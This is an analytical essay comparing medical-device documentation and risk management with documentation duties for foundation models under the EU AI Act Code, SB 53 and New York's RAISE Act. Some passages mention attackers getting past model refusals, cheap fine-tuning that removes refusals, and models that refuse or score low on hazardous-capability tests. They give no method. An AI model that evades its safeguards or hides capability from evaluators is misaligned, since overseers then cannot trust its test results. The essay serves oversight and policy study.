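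Under EU device law, a device with both a medical and a non-medical purpose must meet the requirements for both (European Union, 2017). That works for two purposes, but under the same rule, a model that thousands of businesses use for different jobs would have to meet the requirements for all of those jobs.

Suppose a developer sells a model for writing software, and some users ask it whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. The developer could organize its technical file around permitted uses, capabilities, or foreseeable misuse.

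If the file lists only permitted uses, the developer writes "programming assistance" and perhaps bans medical advice in its usage policy. The file stays short, the tests cover code, and builders know which uses the developer will take responsibility for. But someone with a headache is unlikely to read the policy before asking the model for advice, and the developer can reduce its duties by drafting the list carefully. Medical device law has the same weakness, because software becomes a medical device only if its manufacturer intends a medical purpose.

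The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this kind of drafting for finished AI systems. If a company presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Banning a use in the terms of service would not help if the company's examples or advertising promoted it. A tool presented only to programmers would keep its narrow purpose, but if its maker advertised it as an assistant for any question, the maker could be responsible for many more uses. Medication advice would probably be a high-risk use where device law treats the software as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

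Law firms disagree about who sets a tool's intended purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reads the draft as saying that the provider does. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines the purpose and may take on the provider's duties, although it accepts that the draft in effect presumes high-risk purposes for broadly marketed tools. The Act's definition refers to the use "intended by the provider", which favours Mayer Brown's reading. DLA Piper's reading makes most sense for a business that uses a general tool for a purpose of its own. It does not help with the ibuprofen question. The Act places no deployer's duties on people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so if users set the purpose, nobody would write a file on medication.

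If the file were organised by capabilities, the developer would test the model on doses and drug interactions and record how often it was wrong, regardless of how it marketed the model. The AI Act already uses capabilities to define its upper tier. But the list of things to test would be open-ended, because the same model can also answer questions about tax, wiring and child custody. Test scores also do not measure harm, since a model that is right 95 per cent of the time could hurt more people than one that is right 60 per cent of the time if many more people trust it.

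A list of foreseeable misuses is shorter. The AI Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose, and device makers already have to estimate its risks. The category includes sensible questions that a chatbot was not intended to answer, though "misuse" is an odd word for them. A developer can expect health questions, for example, because people put them to every widely available chatbot. But developers must guess these uses before release, and it can suit a company to overlook some.

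After release, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can replace some of the guesses about how people will use it with counts, but few publish them. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a review for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that developers share information on how people use their models, and named Anthropic's reports as an early exception.

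Foreseeable use, corrected by observed use, seems the best basis for deciding what an ordinary file should cover. Permitted uses are still needed to divide responsibility between developer and builder, and capability tests are needed to cover rare but severe dangers. In the example, the developer would estimate how many conversations concern medicines and either report the error rate or explain why it had not measured it. Device makers are already familiar with the duty to explain such gaps.

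Lawmakers could also name certain uses themselves. EU medical device law covers a list of products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, because they resemble medical devices and carry similar risks. A similar list for foundation models might include medication advice. Every developer whose model could give such advice would then have to test it for that use, however the developer marketed it.

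### Master files: showing secrets only to the regulator

A supplier may refuse to give its customers information that a regulator needs to judge the customers' products. American medical regulators solved this problem long ago with master files. The FDA's *Device Master Files* describes the system for devices, and similar systems exist for drugs, biological products, food additives and veterinary medicines.

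A company that makes a plastic for heart valves and keeps the recipe secret can send the recipe and its safety data to the FDA as a master file. The FDA gives the file a reference number. When a valve maker applies for approval, the plastics company gives it a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file, and the valve maker includes the letter in its application. FDA staff can then read the recipe without the valve maker seeing it. The plastics company can give letters to other customers too, so it only has to write the file once.

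Several rules protect the customer. The supplier must tell its customers before it changes the material or the process, because a change could turn an approved device into a different one. The supplier can't withdraw its authorisation after the FDA has used the file and approved the device. The FDA may inspect the supplier's premises. An incomplete or inaccurate master file can damage the customer's application, so customers have a reason to press their suppliers for complete and accurate files.

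The foundation model market has the same structure, with a few suppliers, many customers and valuable secrets. The EU's form partly resembles a master file. A developer gives exact training figures to the AI Office but not to builders, and a national authority examining a builder's system can request model documentation through the AI Office.

But a master file works because somebody reads it when the customer applies for approval. Many makers of high-risk AI systems will assess their own products, so an authority may never open the model's documentation unless it has a reason to investigate. The idea has most promise for medical devices, since many need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that EU governments authorise to assess products. Yet the Code's form covers only the AI Office, national authorities and builders, so a notified body assessing a diagnostic tool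 could see the toolmaker's tests and the builders' version of the model documentation, but not the developer's account of its training choices.

A master file system for models would need to give notified bodies confidential access, identify the exact version of the model, and require the developer to warn its customers before changing it. Large developers may resist, because medical customers are a small part of their business, whereas the plastics company depends on the valve makers who buy from it. Secrecy also leaves the builder legally responsible for a component it cannot examine. Confidential review can assure a regulator about the model's data, but the builder still needs test results for its own use.

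### When a modifier takes on the developer's duties

A builder that fine-tunes a model may produce one that the original technical file no longer describes. The European Commission (2025) treats the builder as the developer of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guidelines take it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The Commission expects few modifications to meet this threshold at present.

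Under these guidelines, later training by the original developer never creates a new model, and the developer updates the existing documentation. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, control over the model's weights may help decide whether the customer or the developer made the modification.

Builders often cannot apply the one-third test, because the Code's form doesn't give them the original model's training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, but builders get only a range for the number of parameters and no figure for the amount of data. If a builder can neither find nor estimate the original compute, it must instead use a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

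The fallback can be far stricter than the real test. Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model has no systemic risk. The real test sets the threshold at one third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. A builder that doesn't know the original figure has to use 3.3 × 10²², which is 60 times lower. If it fine-tunes with 10²³ FLOP, it becomes a developer only because it lacks a figure that the original developer could easily have supplied. Builders therefore have reason to ask for the figure, and developers that want their models widely adapted have reason to supply it.

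A builder that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, so the builder must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large modification.

Computing power is a poor measure of some dangerous changes. Training a downloadable model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission could still find that such a modification significantly changed the systemic risk, since the one-third threshold is only indicative. But a modifier who stays well below it will probably assume they have no duties, and no one's technical file will describe the altered model.

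A business can also acquire duties without training a model. Under Article 25 of the Act, which the draft guidelines of 2026 summarise, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an existing system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A clinic might do this by offering the coding assistant to patients as a medication adviser. It would then need a technical file for the whole system and would rely on the developer for most of the file's information about the model.

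### Model cards, system cards and what developers publish

Model cards and system cards have a different origin from the technical file, though people sometimes call them an AI model's technical file. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2018 as short public summaries of a model's intended use and its performance for different groups of people. A system card covers the model together with its safeguards and often reports safety tests at length. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and some later cards from the large developers are well over a hundred pages long.

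Developers write these cards for the public and mostly choose what goes in them. They can omit a bad result, summarise a test without giving the protocol, or describe the training data in one sentence. The law fixes what a technical file must contain, and an authority can demand more. A regulator would learn most by reading both a system card and the Code's form, because a good card contains many of the test results missing from the form, and the form requires figures on data, computing power and energy that the cards often leave out.

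The distinction is less sharp in California, where a system card or model card can serve as the report that SB 53 requires on each new frontier model, if it contains the required information. The card is then a legal document, but it still doesn't show which evidence supports compliance with each requirement.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest measure of what developers make public. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six. The mean score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

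The fall in scores overstates the change in the companies' behaviour, because the researchers changed the indicators for this edition and, according to the summary in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to meet. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30 per cent of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. The scores are also a year old and cover models that their makers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, both listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

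Most of the omissions are in subjects that a technical file should cover. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effects the models have. Most published evaluations, but often without enough detail to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

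Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. All of them except Midjourney and xAI have signed the Code's transparency chapter and so promised to give builders a general description of the architecture and a size range. A company that scores low for publication may still have a good confidential file, but the public cannot judge it. For these companies, the AI Office is the only outsider who can check the exact figures.

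Releasing the weights did not guarantee good documentation either. The five companies with downloadable models scored higher on average than the eight without, but three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged only 30. That weakens the case for the open-source exemption.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best in the index. On the resources used to build a model, these four companies averaged around five times as many points as the other nine. Business customers may ask for more paperwork, as the valve maker does of its plastics supplier. But with only four such companies, and IBM far ahead of everyone, the index can't be used to tell whether this explains the gap or whether it reflects the habits of a few firms.

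## The risk file: recording hazards, tests and the decision to release

While a technical file describes a product, a risk file records what the maker thought could go wrong, what it did about each danger, and why it accepted the remaining risk. Medical device makers usually organise theirs according to the international standard ISO 14971, last revised in 2019. An inspector should be able to pick any hazard in the file and trace it to a decision.

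### One hazard in an infusion pump

ISO 14971 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to it. Harm is the resulting injury or damage, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

For example, a hospital pump delivers morphine into a patient's vein. The hazard is an excessive dose. A nurse who means to enter 5 millilitres an hour types 50, and the pump starts. The patient is now in a hazardous situation but not yet harmed. Harm occurs if the patient stops breathing before anyone notices.

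The manufacturer estimates the risk, often by splitting the probability into the chance that the hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then causes harm. Suppose this error goes unnoticed in one infusion out of 100,000, and one such error in ten kills the patient. The probability of death is 1/100,000 × 1/10, or one in a million per infusion. If hospitals run two million infusions a year on these pumps, the manufacturer should expect about two deaths a year.

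The manufacturer must set its criteria for acceptable risk in a plan before it does this analysis. If its limit for fatal harm is one in 10 million infusions, the pump's risk is too high and needs a control. The standard ranks safer design first, then protective measures in the device, then warnings and training. A label telling nurses to check the rate is therefore the last resort. The manufacturer might instead program the pump with a maximum rate for each drug and block anything higher.

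If that limit stops 99 errors in 100, the risk falls to one death in 100 million infusions, or about one death every 50 years. The manufacturer has to verify that the limit is in the finished pump and that it works. It also has to look for new hazards the limit creates. For example, a cancer patient who has built up a tolerance to morphine may need more than the limit allows.

Some risk remains, because a nurse can still select the wrong drug from the list. The manufacturer compares this remaining risk with its criteria and either accepts it or adds another control. If no further control is practicable, the manufacturer can weigh the risk against the medical benefit. Finally, it judges all the pump's remaining risks together.

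### The same chain for help with a cyberattack

The Code of Practice's safety and security chapter sets out a similar process for models with systemic risk. The developer identifies risks, writes scenarios for each, estimates probability and severity, and compares the result with criteria it has already set. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and starts again. Every developer must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; help with large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.

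| Step | Infusion pump | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Excessive dose of morphine | Ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| Hazardous situation | Pump runs at ten times the prescribed rate | An unskilled extortionist gets past the model's refusals and finds a hospital with an unpatched server |
| Harm | Patient stops breathing | Hospital loses its records and has to delay treatment |
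| Estimate | Error rates from hospitals and user trials | Test scores, plus guesses about attackers |
| Control | Maximum rate for each drug | Training to refuse, filters, access for vetted users only |
| Remaining risk | Nurse selects the wrong drug | New ways around the filters; theft of the weights |
| Acceptance | Comparison with a limit on harm | Comparison with a capability tier |

Controls can create new hazards here too. A filter that blocks attack code also blocks the hospital's own security staff when they test their network.

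The two estimates stay accurate for different lengths of time. Nurses make typing errors independently and at a fairly steady rate, so last year's figures are a reasonable guide to next year's. Attackers learn from each other, so if one of them posts a way around a filter online, a filter that stopped 99 per cent of attempts before release may stop very few a week later.

The acceptance criteria also apply at different points in the chain. The pump maker's limit concerns deaths, while the Code requires developers to define risk tiers by what the model can do, such as completing an attack on a well-defended company network without human help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A capability is much easier to test than a harm, but it is only the start of the chain. The developer therefore has to explain why a model below the tier poses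 an acceptable risk, with a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model or the safeguards fail.

### How a safety case differs

In device law, the technical file includes the results of risk management, while the working records stay in the risk file. An inspector can learn how the pump's alarm works from the technical file, but needs the risk file to find out why the company accepted one death in 100 million infusions.

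A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. The writer begins with the conclusion that the system is safe enough, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. A risk file begins with the hazards, so a company can complete one properly and find that it should not sell the product.

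According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, safety cases for advanced AI usually rest on one of three arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The argument a developer chooses determines which tests it needs. For example, a developer can support the claim that its model cannot break into a company network by showing that the model fails realistic exercises. If a new version passes those exercises, the developer can no longer make that claim and needs evidence about its safeguards, such as the results of experts' attempts to defeat them.

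### What goes into the Model Report

The Model Report combines parts of a risk file and a safety case. A developer that follows the Code gives the report to the AI Office by the time it releases a model with systemic risk, and must keep the report up to date afterwards.

Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe the model's architecture, training, capabilities and available versions, and how people use it or will use it, including to build other models. The developer must also specify how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, which is the text the developer gives the model before a user types anything.

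Measure 7.2 covers the decision to release. The developer gives a detailed justification for accepting the risks and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the cyberattack example, the developer might write that it accepts the risk because the model completed none of 20 simulated network attacks, and that one success would invalidate this justification. The developer also describes how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The Code doesn't require the developer to name the person who made the decision.

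The evidence under Measure 7.3 includes the risk scenarios and estimates, the assumptions about use, and a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model at its full capability. The developer must supply all the evaluation results that help to explain the risks, and say how it ran and scored each evaluation and how it got the model's best performance. It must also describe the safeguards and their limitations, its security measures, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

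For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of test inputs and the model's outputs. These can show why a model scored badly. A model that fails a hacking test because it refuses to try is much more dangerous than one that tries and fails, since a user may find a way around the refusal.

Five samples are too few to find every problem. If the model refused in 10 per cent of the test runs, the chance that five random samples include at least one refusal is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With 30 samples it is about 96 per cent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it is not in the random sample.

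Measure 7.4 adds reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, where confidentiality allows. The developer explains why it chose an evaluator, or why it was entitled to go without one. The Code requires these evaluators to be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows how one non-profit evaluator handles this. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It still depends on these companies for access before release.

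Under Measure 7.5, the developer reports anything about the model that changes risks beyond the model itself. One example is a training method that makes it easier to spread training across many sites.

A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once. The interim version needs only the material under Measures 7.2 and 7.5. The AI Office may therefore receive the reasons for releasing a model three weeks before the test results that support them.

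### The records behind the report

Measure 10.1 requires more detailed documentation covering the model's architecture, how the model fits into larger AI systems, the evaluations and the safeguards. The developer supplies it if the AI Office asks.

The developer must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and, where it relies on a particular method to comply, its reasons for choosing that method. If its security team wanted another month of testing and a vice-president decided that two weeks were enough, that decision would belong in these records. The public almost never sees them, but an accident investigator would probably want them first.

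The Code lets developers keep this information in scattered places and compile it only on request. ISO 14971 also allows the documents to be kept in different places, but the risk file must at least point to them, and the manufacturer must be able to trace each hazard to its controls and remaining risk. The Code has no such requirement for key decisions. A developer could meet a request by searching two years of chat messages for the reasons behind a release, and some of those reasons may never have been written down. A dated log with one page per decision would take little effort and be far more convincing.

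### Making a test repeatable

A score in a risk file is only useful if someone else could run the test again. The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, methods, code and conditions. In practice the developer needs to record at least the following:

| What to record | Why a second tester needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and which safeguards were on | A filtered model may score far lower than the same model without filters |
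| Prompts and settings | Small changes in wording can change the score |
| Tools, time and computing power available to the model | A model that can run code may solve tasks that it otherwise fails |
| Number of attempts per task | More attempts mean more successes |
| Questions, answer format and scoring method | An easier format can hide a real improvement |
| Raw outputs | A tester can rescore them and look for refusals or cheating |

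A test result can depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. A model that completes an attack in 10 per cent of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 per cent of the time, and an attacker can usually try again. The same ability could therefore be reported as a success rate of either 10 or 65 per cent.

A test of OpenAI's o3 model shows the effect of the answer format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI used a virology test in which the model picked one answer from a list. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran it in the harder format it recommends, which requires the model to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. Anyone who saw only the first pair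 of scores would have concluded that o3 posed no greater risk in this area than o1.

The most detailed public checklist is STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. The criteria include most of the items above, as well as a comparison with human performance, an example question, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Developers can withhold dangerous details if they show them to an independent body that vouches for them. STREAM applies to published reports, which need only one sample answer, but the developer's internal file should contain all the answers.

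Outside testers already record some of this routinely. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 states that SecureBio tested two pre-release versions between 2 and 9 April 2026 with the biological content filters off. Even with good records, old scores may not be comparable with new ones. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that this is generally true of scores in its earlier system cards, because its graders, data sets and evaluations change. To show a trend, a developer has to rerun the old models on the new test, which it can do only if it has kept them.

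### The test-record clause in New York's RAISE bill

The first version of New York's RAISE bill, which the State Senate published in March 2025, would have required large developers to record the tests and results used in "any assessment" of a frontier model, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The bill would also have required annual independent audits.

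The legislature passed a narrower version, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces. It dropped the audits, and the clause now covered only assessments that the act or the developer's own safety protocol required. It would probably not have covered an experiment that a researcher ran on their own initiative. The detail requirement and the retention period stayed. Developers had to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible". The attorney general could ask to see the safety protocol, but the bill gave nobody a similar right to see the test records.

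Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, but only after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendments repealed the whole article and replaced it with one close to California's law.

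The final text from the New York State Senate omits the test-record clause and contains only the five-year rule for redacted material, so developers need not keep enough detail for anyone to repeat a test. The new state office that administers the act may consider further reporting requirements, so it could restore part of the clause by regulation. For now, a developer that follows the EU Code has to document its tests much more thoroughly under the Code than under the New York act.

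### What the published documents contain

The public can't judge the full Model Reports because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Researchers have instead graded the frameworks and system cards that companies publish. A framework resembles the plan that ISO 14971 requires before the analysis starts.

The most detailed grading is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the non-profit SaferAI produced in December 2025. SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave equal weight to four areas.

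| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
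| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which means much of the shortfall comes from not doing things that at least one competitor already does. Almost no company described a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed before. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

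SaferAI graded only written commitments, against a deliberately ambitious standard, so the low scores don't prove that the companies manage risk badly. A company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Some of the frameworks have changed since the grading, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026.

Reed and colleagues examined test records instead, comparing the public reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, with the STREAM checklist. Two analysts usually graded each test independently, the three authors settled disagreements together, and the companies could comment before publication. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria the study counted, but the documentation for individual tests scored much lower. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria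 at least in part, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

None of the three reports included an example question, fully explained how testers drew out the model's best performance, or specified what results would have changed its conclusion. Google also left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten human experts on three of six tests.

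The three authors, who had all helped to write STREAM, chose these reports because they were among the most detailed. The models are now old, and their reports came out before the Code's reporting duties began. But newer evidence suggests the problem is wider. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) applied a common record format to 101,843 published results for 5,816 models and found systematic gaps in reporting.

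### Guesses in the risk table

Carpenter and Ezell object to drug-style approval because nobody can put a probability on an unprecedented harm, and the same objection applies to risk tables. The pump maker can count typing errors in hospitals, but a developer has no comparable data on AI-assisted attacks on a power grid. If the developer writes "unlikely" in a table beside a severity score and a green box, the word looks like a measurement, and managers may rely on it. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies lack clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk and for linking a model's capabilities to those levels.

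Device makers have long faced a milder version of this problem. If a manufacturer cannot estimate a probability, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and apply criteria set in advance for such cases. The related standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, goes further and has manufacturers classify how dangerous their software is on the assumption that it will fail. An AI developer could likewise start by assuming that users will get past its filters, then assess what the model could do. The Code already moves toward this approach by requiring developers to compare the model with safeguards to the model at full capability.

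The developer can also separate what it measured from what it guessed. In the cyberattack example, it can measure how often the model completes a simulated attack and how often experts defeat the filters. It has to guess how many criminals will try and how many would have succeeded without the model. If it guesses that the yearly chance of a €1 billion attack is between one in 1,000 and one in ten, the expected yearly loss is between €1 million and €100 million. The Code allows the developer to record either that range or just the word "moderate", but the range is more honest.

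This answers only part of the objection. A file with honest guesses can show that one model is riskier than another, or that a safeguard helps, but it cannot show that the total risk is below a given number. Capability tiers do not solve this, because choosing a tier also requires a guess. Companies publish too little for false precision to be the main problem. SaferAI found that none of the 12 companies published probability or severity scores for its risks.

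### Paperwork for a decision already made

The other objection is that staff will write the file to support a release their managers have already decided on. The best-known example is the safety case that BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence completed in 2005 for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died.

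*The Nimrod Review*, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. This assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise, which missed the danger that caused the fire. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and had not made this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

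AI developers face similar pressure, but from a launch date rather than an assumption that the product is safe. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code offers some protection by making developers define acceptable risk in advance, so they can't simply raise their tolerance when deciding on a release. That helps, but developers write the criteria and can rewrite them. According to SaferAI, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. By then the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

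Other parts of the record make this kind of rewriting easier to catch. A developer that writes down before a test which result would stop the release will find it harder to explain that result away afterwards. STREAM also asks how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. A period as short as two days could suggest to a regulator that the review was rushed. Kierans and colleagues recommend recording the trade-offs between risks and the reasons for each choice, partly to prevent the "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts that preceded the Fukushima disaster.

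None of this works if the readers behave as QinetiQ did. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand, and written in-house rather than by contractors. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" to remind their writers to manage risk rather than assume safety.

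## Version and change records

A manufacturer needs a rule for deciding when a change makes a product a different product, because its other records all refer to the product by a name or number. A test report covers only the version that engineers tested. An incident report helps investigators only if they can tell which version hurt someone. If complaints fall after a design change, the company needs to know which customers have the new design before it can count the fall as evidence that the design works.

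When a part changes, engineers usually check whether the old and new versions are interchangeable. If the change affects the part's form, fit or function, they give the new version its own number. A switch should therefore get a new number if its spring is made stiffer, but not if only its shipping box changes.

### Batches, devices and design changes

Drug makers give a number to each batch, the quantity they make in one production run under the same conditions. The batch record lists the ingredients, equipment, steps and test results, and every pack carries the batch number. If some tablets turn out to be contaminated, the company can recall that batch and leave the rest on sale.

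Medical devices carry a unique device identifier, which has two parts. The device identifier specifies the manufacturer and model, and the production identifier gives details such as the lot, serial number or expiry date. EU device law applies the same scheme to software. If a change affects the software's original performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data, the manufacturer needs a new device identifier, and the software counts as a new device for regulatory purposes. A bug fix or security patch normally needs only a new production identifier.

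An identifier shows only that something changed, so a design change record is needed to explain what changed and why. Under ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, the manufacturer must judge how a change affects function, safety and intended use, check that it works, and approve it before implementing it. The manufacturer must also consider how the change affects products already delivered.

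### General Motors and the unchanged part number

From 2002, General Motors (GM) made cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring could pull the key out of the "Run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The front airbags could also fail to inflate in a crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*.

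GM later hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told a Senate committee that one engineer had approved the switch although it was far below GM's specification. In 2006 the same engineer authorised a stiffer version but kept the old part number. McSwain Engineering (2014), which examined the switches for a plaintiff, measured 9.24 newton-centimetres of turning force in a 2005 switch and 17.57 in a new replacement part.

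The improvement made new cars safer but hid the fault in the old ones. GM's investigators saw that the airbag failures stopped after model year 2007, but they could not explain why the same switch would behave differently in later cars. One investigator suspected that someone had changed the switch, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). When they asked the engineer in 2009, he denied that it had been changed.

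GM did have records of the change. In a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, published as *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), a congresswoman cited two June 2006 records, an entry in GM's quality tracking system and an email to five employees. Valukas replied that the recipients worked mostly on warranty matters and did not know about the airbag problem. The people investigating the airbags had little reason to search for a change to the part because its number had stayed the same.

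In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Chevrolet Cobalt took two switches apart and compared them. GM began the recall ten months later. A chronology from the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) still listed the date the new switch entered production as "unknown".

The shared number also made the recall harder because mechanics had trouble telling whether a spare switch was defective, as Reuters reported in *Repair shop owners say it is still possible to purchase GM brand* (2014). GM had to extend the recall to cars from model years 2008 to 2011, because repairers might have put defective switches into cars built with good ones.

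By September 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, while IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reported 124 confirmed deaths. GM forfeited $900 million. The unchanged part number was only one cause of the delay. GM's engineers had treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers, partly because they did not realise that it disabled the airbags, and Valukas found no sense of urgency even as deaths mounted. But a new part number would have given investigators the explanation years earlier.

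### Boeing and the missing removal record

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

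The bolts had been in place when the fuselage reached Boeing's factory. On 1 September 2023 workers found five faulty rivets beside the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which had supplied the fuselage, was responsible for the repair, but only Boeing's staff could open the plug to give its workers access.

Boeing's procedure required a removal record before anyone opened the door plug. The record would have cancelled the earlier quality approval, listed the steps for putting the plug back and required an inspector to check the result, but nobody created one. The only written mention of the removal was in an informal tool that staff used to chase delayed work. On 17 September, staff wrote there that any removal would need a record first, and the next morning they wrote that a mechanic was opening the door. Boeing did not treat these entries as production records, so they did not lead to an inspection.

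NTSB investigators had to reconstruct the work from messages, timecards and photographs. A photograph taken on the evening of 19 September showed the plug closed, with bolts missing from all three visible positions. The next day an inspector gave the final approval for the job that had revealed the bad rivets. She checked that colleagues had signed off the rivet work but did not look at the aircraft, where wall panels already covered the plug. None of the staff who gave statements said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

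Another record from the same repair was false. A contract mechanic had signed that he had replaced the rivets, but someone had only painted over them. Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another he worked on that day. Boeing's inspectors caught the mistake because they had an entry to compare with the rivets.

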